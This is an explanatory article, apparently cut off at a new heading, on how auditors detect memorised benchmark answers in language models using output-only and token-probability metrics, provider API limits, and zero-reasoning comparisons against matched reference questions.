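# Detecting memorised benchmark answers with text-only metrics and with token probabilities

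## What a memorised answer is and what an auditor can observe

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and people use a language model's score on it to measure what the model can do. The score is misleading if the model saw the questions and answers during training and recalls the answers instead of working them out. An auditor, meaning anyone who tests a model from outside, can look for signs of recall in the text the model generates or in the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer. Some providers hide those probabilities, so an auditor may have only the text to work with.

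*The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a grade-school word problem in which Jack has 6 books in a stack 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch. How many pages does a book have on average? The stack holds 12 × 80 = 960 pages, so the average is 960 / 6 = 160. Suppose two models both answer 160, but one calculates the answer while the other saw the problem in training and recalls the answer without working it out. A scoring script gives each model one point, so an auditor can't tell from the scores which model memorised the answer.

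Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, became standard in model releases after August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and leakage of the tasks into training data as the reasons for dropping it.

### Contamination and memorisation

Contamination means that some of the benchmark's questions or answers are in the training data, while memorisation refers to the model's behaviour. A memorised answer is a correct answer that the model gives because it saw the question and answer in training, in the same words or different ones, and not because it solved the question.

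Contamination can happen without bad intent. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for web-scale text, traces it to several sources. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web. Online quizzes and newer benchmarks reuse old items, as happened with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Papers and blogs also print items as examples. In most of the contaminated entries, both the question and the answer appeared word for word.

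Training on a benchmark's test questions often raises a model's score on them, but not always. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write that testing on such questions will overstate a model's performance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved about as few problems as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, the score rose sharply to its ceiling. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a review of 50 papers, report the same pattern from earlier work, in which models needed repeated exposure to a text to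 recall it word for word, and larger models did so more easily.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how often larger models recall answers they were trained on. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four candidate values and no clue as to which was right, then fine-tuned one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the rest. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, in two formats. Accuracy on the exposed tasks rose from the 25% expected from guessing to between 28% and 36%, depending on the model and the programming language. The size of the gain surely depends on the training settings, but the models still chose wrongly most of the time after dozens of exposures. Singh also warns that a model that reproduces a benchmark item verbatim has certainly seen it, but might have answered correctly anyway.

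Exposure to a paraphrase is harder to trace than exposure to the original. In Lan and colleagues' paraphrase of the problem above, Maria has a pile of 6 tomes, but the numbers and the answer, 160, stay the same. Developers commonly clean their training data by searching for matching strings, which misses rewordings like this one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such rewordings in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark item. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. The best published filter they tried removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and almost none for MBPP.

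The evidence is mixed on whether a model can recall an answer when the problem is worded differently from the version it saw. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems but kept the numbers, their contaminated models went back to solving essentially none of them. In Singh's experiment, rewording the tasks left the gain from contamination almost unchanged, at 3 to 10 percentage points. Singh's models have 7 and 31 billion parameters, at least twenty times as many as Schaeffer's largest. Size is a plausible reason for the difference, although the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

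Training on benchmark questions can inflate a score in ways that no test for memorised answers can catch. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half. The gain on the other half cannot come from memorised answers, because the model never saw those answers.

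### One question or a whole benchmark

An auditor can ask whether a model recalled a particular answer, or whether it does better on a whole set of questions than its skill explains. The first is much harder to determine. Even with access to the training data, it is not obvious what should count as contamination. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether a fragment of a question is enough, and whether one appearance in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model any advantage. They judge a measure of contamination by whether it identifies the questions on which the model actually benefited.

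Without the training data, an auditor has to infer exposure from the model's behaviour, and a single question gives only weak evidence. Fu and colleagues used text from models' pretraining data to test three assumptions that question-level detectors commonly rely on, and found that detectors based on them did little better than random guessing. Averages over hundreds of questions are steadier because luck on individual items largely cancels out, so Lan and colleagues aim for a verdict on the benchmark as a whole. Such a verdict does not identify which answers the model memorised, and the average may barely change if only a small share of the benchmark leaked.

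### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words, or digits. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of each token's probability, called its log-probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 1, and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

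Greedy decoding and sampling are two common ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature setting adjusts these probabilities by dividing every logit by a constant before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the most likely token, and temperatures above 1 spread it more evenly.

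Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The table gives each token's logit, its probability, and its log-probability, which is calculated from the logits.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Text under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.59 | all |
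| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.32 | |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.91 | 0.07 | |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.51 | 0.02 | |

An auditor who sees only the last column learns only that "all" was chosen. The probabilities also show that "the" was fairly close behind and that "that" was very unlikely. At a temperature of 0.1, "all" would have a probability of 0.95, and the greedy text would be the same.

The same thing happens with the stack of books. A model that gives 160 a probability of 0.90 prints 160, and so does one that gives it 0.35 and scatters the rest over wrong numbers. A third model, which gives 160 a probability of 0.34 and 180 a probability of 0.36, prints 180. In the text this looks like any other wrong answer, though the correct one lost by only 0.02. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 recovers some of this information. In a hundred draws, "all" would appear about 44 times, give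 or take 5. But the auditor pays for every draw, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand would probably not appear in a hundred.

Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training on a test set changes token probabilities long before it changes the generated text. They scored the generated solutions and also measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of the reference text. Including a single copy of the test set in training pushed the loss of almost all their models below the level that they estimated clean training could reach with unlimited computing power, but it hardly changed the score. The models were very small and the loss covered whole worked solutions, so the result may not carry over fully to short final answers from large models.

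A high sampling temperature can also hide recall from an auditor. In the same experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 2 for lightly contaminated models and up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. To reproduce a long solution from memory, a model has to get nearly every token right, and each random draw can produce a wrong one. A short answer such as 160 has fewer tokens to get wrong, but greedy decoding is still safer for detecting recall.

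### Two families of metric

Output-only metrics use only the generated text, so an auditor can compute them for any model that answers questions. Logit-based metrics need token probabilities, which an auditor can get from an open-weight model by downloading and running it. For an API-only model, which is accessible only through the provider's interface, the available probabilities depend on what that interface returns.

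Lan and colleagues use two metrics from each family. All four involve a zero-reasoning answer, which is the final answer a model gives when its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) is suppressed. The assumption is that a model that can't work through the problem has to give whatever answer it can produce immediately.

Accuracy is the share of questions where the model's generated answer matches the correct one. Consistency is the share of questions where the model gives the same answer with zero reasoning as after full reasoning, so the auditor can measure it without knowing the correct answers. First-token probability, a logit-based metric, is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer. Length-normalised answer probability, also logit-based, uses every token of the correct answer and corrects for length, since longer answers would otherwise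 look less likely.

None of these four numbers means much by itself. Any decent model answers *two plus two* with a confident and correct 4, whether or not it remembers a particular test. *LogitTrace* (2025) defines a memorised sequence as one to which the model gives a high probability and a clear lead over every alternative, and that 4 would satisfy both conditions.

Measurements by Lan and colleagues show the same problem. They tested Qwen2.5-Math, an open-weight mathematics model, on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems released after the model's training data ended. With its reasoning suppressed, the model still got 23% of them right, with an average first-token probability of 0.41, because the questions are easy. They then fine-tuned the same model on paraphrases of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on the originals from that half. Accuracy was 24%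 and first-token probability was 0.33. An auditor could not have identified the contaminated benchmark from the raw accuracies, and would have picked the wrong one from the first-token probabilities.

Both families therefore rest on a comparison. An auditor could compare the suspect model with one that has never seen the benchmark, but Lan and colleagues point out that it is very hard to find a model guaranteed not to have seen it. They instead keep the same model and change the questions. The 6 books become 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, which changes the answer from 160 to 270. A model that can do this arithmetic without writing it down should get 270 about as often as it gets 160, whereas having memorised 160 doesn't help it answer the notebook question.

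## Finding out what the model's interface allows

Before choosing a metric, an auditor has to find out what the model's interface allows. Knowing whether the model is open-weight or API-only is not enough, because APIs vary widely. One API returns the probability of the generated token but not of the runner-up. Another returns no probabilities but lets the auditor write the start of the reply.

### Six separate permissions

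The metrics draw on six permissions, and having one of them does not imply having another:

- reading the log-probability of each token the model generated
- reading the log-probabilities of the top few alternatives at each position
- scoring an answer that the auditor supplies, which means feeding the model the correct answer token by token and reading off the probability it gave each one (researchers call this teacher forcing)
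- prefilling the reply, which means writing its first words and having the model continue from there
- switching reasoning off
- having the correct answers, which depends on the benchmark and not on the interface, since some benchmarks keep their test answers private

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, shows that an API can return the log-probability of the generated token without those of the alternatives. One developer found that GPT-5.4 did this, leaving the list of alternatives empty. Another got up to five alternatives from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when the request asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned 20 alternatives, but that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still failed. Some requests with an incomplete set of options also returned no probabilities and no error. An auditor should therefore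 test the exact model shortly before the audit and check that the response contains the expected probabilities.

The table shows which permissions each of the four metrics needs.

| Metric | Correct answers | Reasoning off | Prefill | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Needed | Needed | Optional | Not needed |
| Consistency | Not needed | Needed for one of the two answers | Optional | Not needed |
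| First-token probability | Needed | Needed | Optional | Top alternatives, or scoring of a supplied answer |
| Length-normalised answer probability | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless the auditor can score a supplied answer | Scoring of a supplied answer, or top alternatives at every step |

Prefill is useful even where the table marks it as optional. If the auditor starts the reply with "The answer is", the next token should be the first token of the answer. Without prefill, the auditor has to find where the answer starts in the model's reply.

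### Why returned log-probabilities may not be enough

APIs that return log-probabilities usually attach them to the text the model writes. In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, each piece of output text has a field for its tokens, their log-probabilities and the top alternatives. The format for input text has no such field, so an auditor who pastes the correct answer into the prompt gets no probabilities for it.

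If the API reports probabilities only for generated tokens, the auditor can't always measure even the first-token probability of the correct answer. The model from the previous section gives 180 a probability of 0.36 and the correct answer, 160, a probability of 0.34. If each number is a single token and the model prints 180, the auditor sees the probability of 180 but not of 160. A list of the two most likely tokens would show both. Without such a list, the auditor would have first-token probabilities only for questions where the model's answer began correctly, and their average would look high for almost any model.

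Lists of alternatives are short. Google's API offered between 1 and 20 per position when it introduced the feature, as Dong explained in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025). The correct token may not be among them, but its absence still tells the auditor something. A missing token can't be more likely than the last token on the list, and it can't have more probability than the listed tokens leave over. If the $k$ most likely tokens have probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_k$, then

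$$p_{\text{missing}} \le \min\left(p_k,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right)$$

In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, a list of the top two tokens would show "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. That leaves 0.23, so "your" can have a probability of at most 0.23, and its true probability is 0.15. With $k$ tokens listed, the bound is never above $1/(k+1)$, because the missing token and the $k$ tokens ranked above it have a total probability of at most 1. This limit is 0.17 for five listed tokens and 0.05 for 20.

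The bound is usually much tighter than that, because a few tokens tend to have most of the probability. In one of Dong's examples, a model labels a sentence about a restaurant as neutral with a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.98. The third and last token on the list has a log-probability of −5.6293, or a probability of 0.004, so any token missing from the list has a probability of at most 0.004.

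For an average of first-token probabilities, a bound like this is nearly as good as the exact value. Suppose the correct token is missing for 40 of 500 questions, and the bound is 0.002 each time. The auditor can compute the average once with 0 for each missing probability and once with 0.002. The two results differ by 0.00016, far too little to affect a verdict.

Missing tokens are a bigger problem for the length-normalised answer probability, which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities (the $n$th root of their product, for $n$ tokens). Suppose two tokens of a three-token answer have a probability of 0.9 each, and the third is missing, so the auditor knows only that its probability is at most 0.001. The mean is then at most 0.093. If the third token's true probability is one in a million, the mean is 0.0093, and it could be lower still. So the auditor knows the highest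 value the metric could take, but has no useful lower limit.

Whole answers raise another problem, even when every correct token is on the list. Suppose the correct answer is 160 and the model, which writes numbers digit by digit, prints 180. The auditor can read the probability of 1 at the first position and of 6 at the second. But the third position gives the probability of 0 after 18, and the auditor needs the probability of 0 after 16, which the model never wrote.

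Teacher forcing avoids this, because the auditor supplies the 1 and the 6 before reading the probability of 0. If an API does not offer it, the auditor can instead combine prefill with a list of alternatives. The auditor prefills everything up to the answer and reads the probability of 1, then adds 1 to the prefill and reads the probability of 6, then adds 6 and reads the probability of 0. Each token of the answer takes one request. A small complication is that the provider's software may split the prefilled text differently from how the model would have written it, for instance by treating 16 as one token.

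Dong uses a similar loop to build an auto-complete feature. The program starts with the prompt "The best thing about living in Toronto is the", adds one word each time it sends the prompt, and reads the most likely next words. This wouldn't work for an audit, because a chat model treats a prompt that ends in a partial answer such as 16 as a message to respond to. The partial answer must go in the model's own reply instead. An API that returns alternatives but doesn't allow prefill therefore supports first-token probability but generally not the whole-answer metric.

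### What the providers allow in late 2026

The table gives the rules for several current models, based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Switching reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
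| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | Up-front reasoning only, at "high" effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Yes, at "high" effort or below |

OpenAI allows requests for log-probabilities only when reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the table, has no such level. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this in the entry for Astra's release on 3 September, which also rules out custom temperatures. An auditor therefore can't ask Astra for greedy decoding either, although it is the safer choice for detecting recall.

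The smaller GPT-6 models give an auditor much more access. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Luna returns log-probabilities and does no hidden reasoning. But finding no sign of memorisation in Luna would not rule it out in Astra, because the two models may differ in their training data and in how much of it they can recall.

OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). The rules above name only GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models. The quickest way to find out whether the rules also apply to the new models is to send a test request with log-probabilities switched on and effort set to "none".

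Google has withdrawn access to log-probabilities that it once advertised. Dong announced the feature for Gemini in July 2025, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. A developer later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while 2.5 Flash still did, and asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that the feature was working as intended and that Google no longer returns log-probabilities for the 3.X models. The reply did not cover Gemini 4, so an auditor has to test that model.

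Anthropic's models return no log-probabilities. Developers can call Claude through software written for OpenAI's API, but Anthropic ignores any request for log-probabilities made that way and always leaves that field in the response empty. The request still succeeds, which is another reason to inspect the response. Anthropic directs developers to its native API for some other missing features, such as guaranteed JSON output, but offers no such alternative for log-probabilities.

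Claude also used to allow prefill, an unusual feature that let a developer write the start of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for older models, the developer asks for Claude's favourite colour and supplies the reply up to "it would be green because". An auditor could have supplied "The answer is" in the same way. Anthropic noted in a later version of the guide that prefill worked only with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, switched off.

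Anthropic removed prefill starting with the Claude 4.6 models. The API now rejects requests that use it with the error "This model does not support assistant message prefill", which a developer quoted in the June 2026 forum post *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. The smaller Haiku models kept prefill for longer. In October 2026, Anthropic warned developers that prefill written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on its successor, Haiku 5.5.

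Other providers still accept prefill. LiteLLM, a library that puts many providers' APIs into one format, lists DeepSeek and Mistral on its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*. The page also lists Anthropic without mentioning the newer models, so an auditor should confirm any listing with a test request.

The remaining permission is turning reasoning off, and here too the newest Claude models are the strictest. On Opus 5.5 a request to turn reasoning off returns an error, and on Fable 5.2 reasoning is always on. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off reasoning before the reply but leaves it available between calls to tools such as web search, so an audit question that involves no tools should get an answer without reasoning. Since October 2026 Anthropic's API has reported which of these settings each model accepts, so an auditor can query the API before designing the test.

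### What the auditor loses

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 do not give the auditor token probabilities or a sure way to turn off reasoning. Without probabilities, the auditor cannot compute two of the four metrics. The other two, accuracy and consistency, become less reliable because they also depend on the model answering without reasoning. The auditor can set the lowest available effort ("low" on Astra) and ask in the prompt for an immediate answer, but the model may still reason without showing it.

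Hidden reasoning makes contamination harder to detect. A model that can reason will probably solve both the books problem (160) and its notebook variant (270), whether or not it has memorised 160. The accuracy gap between the benchmark and the new questions then shrinks, and a contaminated model can appear uncontaminated. A small gap on such a model is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark did not leak.

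If the interface doesn't return token probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate some of them. It doesn't help if the interface has no way to turn reasoning off, because the model may then reason before each sample, and the estimates would be for answers given after reasoning.

Providers have several plausible reasons for restricting token probabilities. Probabilities carry far more information about a model than its text does, so a competitor who collects them can train an imitation with fewer requests. They can also expose details of the model's internal design. For models that reason before answering, the probabilities of the visible answer depend on the hidden reasoning, so publishing them could reveal some of it. The restrictions also affect auditors, although none of these reasons concerns benchmarks.

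### Open weights

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model is not restricted by an interface. The software can return logits for the whole vocabulary, rather than a truncated list of tokens, at every position, including positions in text the auditor supplied. Teacher forcing takes one pass through the model per question. The auditor can also write any part of the reply and choose any temperature.

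Two auditors can still get different numbers from the same model. One cause is the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Developers train chat models on text in a particular template, so a missing or misplaced marker can shift the probabilities or change the answer. In some models the template also contains the setting that turns reasoning on or off, so an auditor who builds the prompt by hand may leave reasoning on by accident.

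Numerical precision matters when two answers have similar probabilities. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. In the earlier example, the logits for 180 and 160 differ by $\ln(0.36/0.34)$, or about 0.06. If both logits lie in that range, they may round to the same value, and greedy decoding then depends on how the software breaks ties. The hardware and the number of questions processed at once can also change the rounding. These effects rarely matter for an average over hundreds of questions, but they can change individual answers.

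To save memory, a quantised copy of a model stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. This changes the model's calculations throughout, so the copy may recall less or more than the original on a given question. Testing a quantised copy therefore gives only indirect evidence about the original. The same caution applies to an open-weight model that another company hosts, since the host may run a quantised copy or use its own template. The auditor must run the benchmark questions and the new questions on the same copy, with the same template and precision. Otherwise, a difference in setup could look like a sign of memorised answers.

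## Setting up the comparison: no reasoning and a matched set of new questions

All four metrics use the same test, which Lan and colleagues call the Zero-CoT Probe (CoT is short for chain of thought). Without reasoning, the model answers the benchmark questions and a reference set of matched new questions, such as the one about notebooks. If it does clearly better on the benchmark, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

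### Why the model must not reason

Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math with full reasoning on 500 questions from GSM8K's training split, which the model's developers confirm they trained it on. The model got 95.8% of the original questions right and 96.2% of the reference questions. First-token probability was also similar, at 0.895 on the originals and 0.888 on the reference set, as was length-normalised answer probability, at 0.901 and 0.889. An auditor would have found almost no sign that the model had been trained on the original questions.

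Without reasoning, the model got 42.3% of the GSM8K questions right even after Lan and colleagues had reworded them, but only 33.2% of the reference questions.

Some simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose a model can solve a share $s$ of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share $m$, and that it is equally likely to have memorised easy and hard ones. Memorisation raises the score only on questions the model could not have solved anyway, so the gap between the benchmark and the reference set is

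$$\text{gap} = \big(s + (1-s)\,m\big) - s = (1-s)\,m$$

Without reasoning, $s$ is 0.332 and the gap is 0.091, which gives an $m$ of about 0.14. With full reasoning, $s$ is 0.962, and the same memorised answers would add only half a percentage point to the score, or two or three questions out of 500. Lan and colleagues also tried removing only part of the reasoning. The gap between contaminated and clean questions widened as they removed more, so the test works best with no reasoning.

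### Forcing an immediate answer

On an open-weight model, the auditor can prefill the reply. Lan and colleagues start it with "The final answer is:" followed by `\boxed{`, the code that mathematics models commonly use to box their final answer, so the model has to continue from inside the box. Some models first reason in a marked block, and for these the auditor also has to close the block before any reasoning appears. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) leave the block empty and then add a short opening for the answer. A model could still write 960/6 in the box instead of 160, so the boxes are worth checking for unfinished answers.

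For API-only models without prefill, Lan and colleagues end the question with an instruction to give the final answer in a box, with no reasoning or other text. They checked how often two OpenAI models followed this instruction on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | GSM8K, original and reference | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
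| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

GPT-4o's average reply on the MATH-500 originals fell from 1,982 characters to 18. Neither model used hidden reasoning tokens when told to answer directly.

The few replies that break the no-reasoning rule can still distort the comparison. GPT-4o failed to answer directly on about 29 of the 500 original MATH problems and about 36 of the reference problems. If it reasoned in those cases and got the answers right, the seven extra replies would raise the reference score and shrink the gap by up to 1.4 percentage points. The auditor can avoid this by dropping both questions of a pair whenever either reply breaks the rule.

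On newer models, a short reply is weak evidence that the model didn't reason, because the reasoning may be hidden. The auditor should therefore log the number of reasoning tokens for every reply, which OpenAI includes in the usage data. This matters most for models that always reason to some degree, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which both reject requests that set reasoning effort to "none".

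Even where a model accepts "none", the setting may not work. In the forum thread *Reasoning_effort”: “none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a developer reports asking GPT-5.1 for eight replies with that setting and a limit of 100 tokens each. All eight were empty, and together they used 800 reasoning tokens. Another thread, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, suggests that the limit was the cause. GPT-5.4 used all 100 tokens on reasoning when the developer set a limit, and none when the developer removed it. An auditor might well set such a limit to keep answers short, and a scoring script would then count the empty replies as wrong. The log should also record the full text of each reply and the reason it ended.

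A model may still have reasoned when the response includes no count of thinking tokens. In *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, a developer asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro returned this count at the medium and high thinking settings but not at the low one. Google says thinking cannot be turned off on that model, so the low setting probably involves some reasoning too.

Claude models need a different check. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the newer models return a thinking block with an empty text field by default, even though the model has reasoned. A missing block shows that the model skipped thinking, so the auditor has to check for the block rather than for text inside it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 may skip thinking on simple requests. An auditor could keep only the pairs where neither reply has a thinking block, but most of these would be easy questions, on which memorisation adds little.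 The audit's results should include the number of discarded pairs.

### Building the reference set

Lan and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to turn each benchmark question into a new one. For the books problem, the result looks like this:

| | Benchmark question | Reference question |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 6 books | 5 notebooks |
| Height of the stack | 12 inches | 15 inches |
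| Pages per inch | 80 | 90 |
| Total pages | 12 × 80 = 960 | 15 × 90 = 1,350 |
| Average per item | 960 / 6 = **160** | 1,350 / 5 = **270** |

The model first rewrites the story and changes the numbers. Each number has to keep its order of magnitude, so 50 might become anything from 30 to 80, but not 5 or 500. Whole numbers stay whole, and decimals keep a similar precision. The solution method must not change.

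The model then reworks the original solution with the new numbers to compute the new answer, which should have the same format, length and order of magnitude as the old one. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, independently check the question, solution and answer. If either finds a mistake, the first model tries again.

The two judges check only whether the mathematics is correct. Whether the reference questions are as difficult as the originals depends on how well the first model follows its instructions, so Lan and colleagues also had people check them. Three PhD students and two undergraduates each examined 20 questions for GSM8K and 20 for MATH. They found 99 of the 100 questions for each benchmark accurate, and judged 93 of the GSM8K questions and 94 of the MATH questions to be as difficult as the originals.

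An error rate of 1% would do little harm. If a model can solve a third of the questions, it would lower the model's measured accuracy on the reference set by about a third of a percentage point. The difficulty ratings are more of a concern, because the reference question was harder in nine of the 13 pairs that the raters judged unequal. This is only weak evidence that the reference questions are harder overall, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time and only one person rated each pair.

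The reference set also has to stay private, or a developer could train on it. Lan and colleagues simulated a developer who guesses the method and trains on renumbered questions without knowing the auditor's numbers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three paraphrased and three renumbered versions of each benchmark question. It still did better on the original questions (39.2% correct) than on the reference questions (28.6%). If the training had raised both scores equally, they would have counted the improvement as real skill, which is reasonable for a test of memorised answers.

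Testing an API-only model means sending the reference questions to its provider, which could then train on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) faced this risk with GSM1K, the question set they wrote to match GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They thought providers were unlikely to train on the questions, but held some back in case they did. An auditor who generates questions automatically can make a fresh set for each audit.

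### If the new questions are harder

If the reference questions were slightly harder than the benchmark questions, every model would score lower on them, including models that never saw the benchmark. The auditor could then mistake the gap between the two scores for memorisation.

This seems to have happened with GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 questions that Mirzadeh and colleagues made by changing names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. They reported lower accuracy on the new versions across 25 models and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers, and when they controlled for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the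 eight.

Their measure of how heavy a question's numbers are is easy to compute. It adds up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers $n$ written as digits in the question:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

The books problem contains 12, 80 and 6, so its $\gamma$ is 3.76. The notebook problem, with 15, 90 and 5, has a $\gamma$ of 3.83. This small difference in one pair is harmless, but the auditor should compare the average $\gamma$ of the benchmark with that of the reference set. The models in GSM-Symbolic could write out their calculations. Larger numbers probably reduce accuracy more when a model has to answer immediately, so the averages should match more closely for a zero-reasoning test.

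Lan and colleagues cite the nearly equal scores under full reasoning, 95.8% and 96.2%, as evidence that their two sets are equally difficult. But scores near 100% leave little room for a difference in difficulty to show. Questions that are equally easy with written working can also differ in difficulty without it. For example, 12 × 80 and 13 × 87 both take a few written steps, but most people can do only the first in their heads.

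A better control is a benchmark published after the model's training data ended. The model cannot have memorised the answers, so it should score about the same on the benchmark as on a reference set made from it in the same way. Lan and colleagues tested this with GSM1K. Qwen2.5-Math got 23.3% of the GSM1K questions right and 22.2% of the reference questions made from them. DeepSeek-Math, another open-weight mathematics model, got 16.0% and 18.3% respectively. The differences are in opposite directions, as chance would produce if the two sets were equally hard.

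This control covers only grade-school problems, so an olympiad benchmark would need its own. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1K by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it, which would make the control unreliable for them.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K. Each scored about the same on GSM8K as on GSM1K, but models that old solve few such problems, so their accuracy would barely show a modest difference in difficulty. Tests with people were more informative. In 15 minutes, participants solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1K problems, which suggests that GSM1K was, if anything, slightly easier. Others tried to pick out the one GSM1K problem among five and succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

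### If the new answers are longer or less familiar

A model that has to answer without reasoning often guesses, and it guesses some numbers more often than others. Question writers like neat answers such as 20 or 100. Changing the numbers in a question can turn these answers into 23 or 130, which a model is less likely to guess. The model can then score higher on the benchmark than on the new questions even if it remembers nothing.

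Longer answers cause a similar problem, because the model has more digits to get right. Zhang and colleagues found that their new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so they removed 170 of 1,375 problems to bring the two distributions of answer sizes closer together.

The probability metrics are especially sensitive to this. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, its first-token probability for 160 is the probability of a 1, and for 270 it is the probability of a 2. Numbers in ordinary text begin with 1 more often than with any other digit, so a reference set with fewer answers that begin with 1 could have a lower average first-token probability for that reason alone. The auditor can compare the lengths and first digits of the answers in the two sets before running the test.

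The GSM1K control contains a hint of such an effect. For both models and both probability metrics, the originals scored 0.007 to 0.023 higher than the reference set. Each difference is small enough to be chance, and the four are not independent because they come from the same questions. But the largest, in Qwen2.5-Math's first-token probability, is about half the 0.044 gap between the reworded GSM8K questions, on which the same model was contaminated, and their reference set. An auditor who finds a small gap in first-token probability should therefore check how large a gap the same procedure produces on a clean benchmark.

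An auditor who can get the model's probability for a supplied answer could measure familiarity directly by pairing each correct answer with a different question from the same set. The probability of 160 after an unrelated question reflects only how readily the model produces 160. If the benchmark's answers still score higher than the reference set's after this shuffling, at least part of the gap between the two sets is not due to recall.

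### If the model can calculate silently

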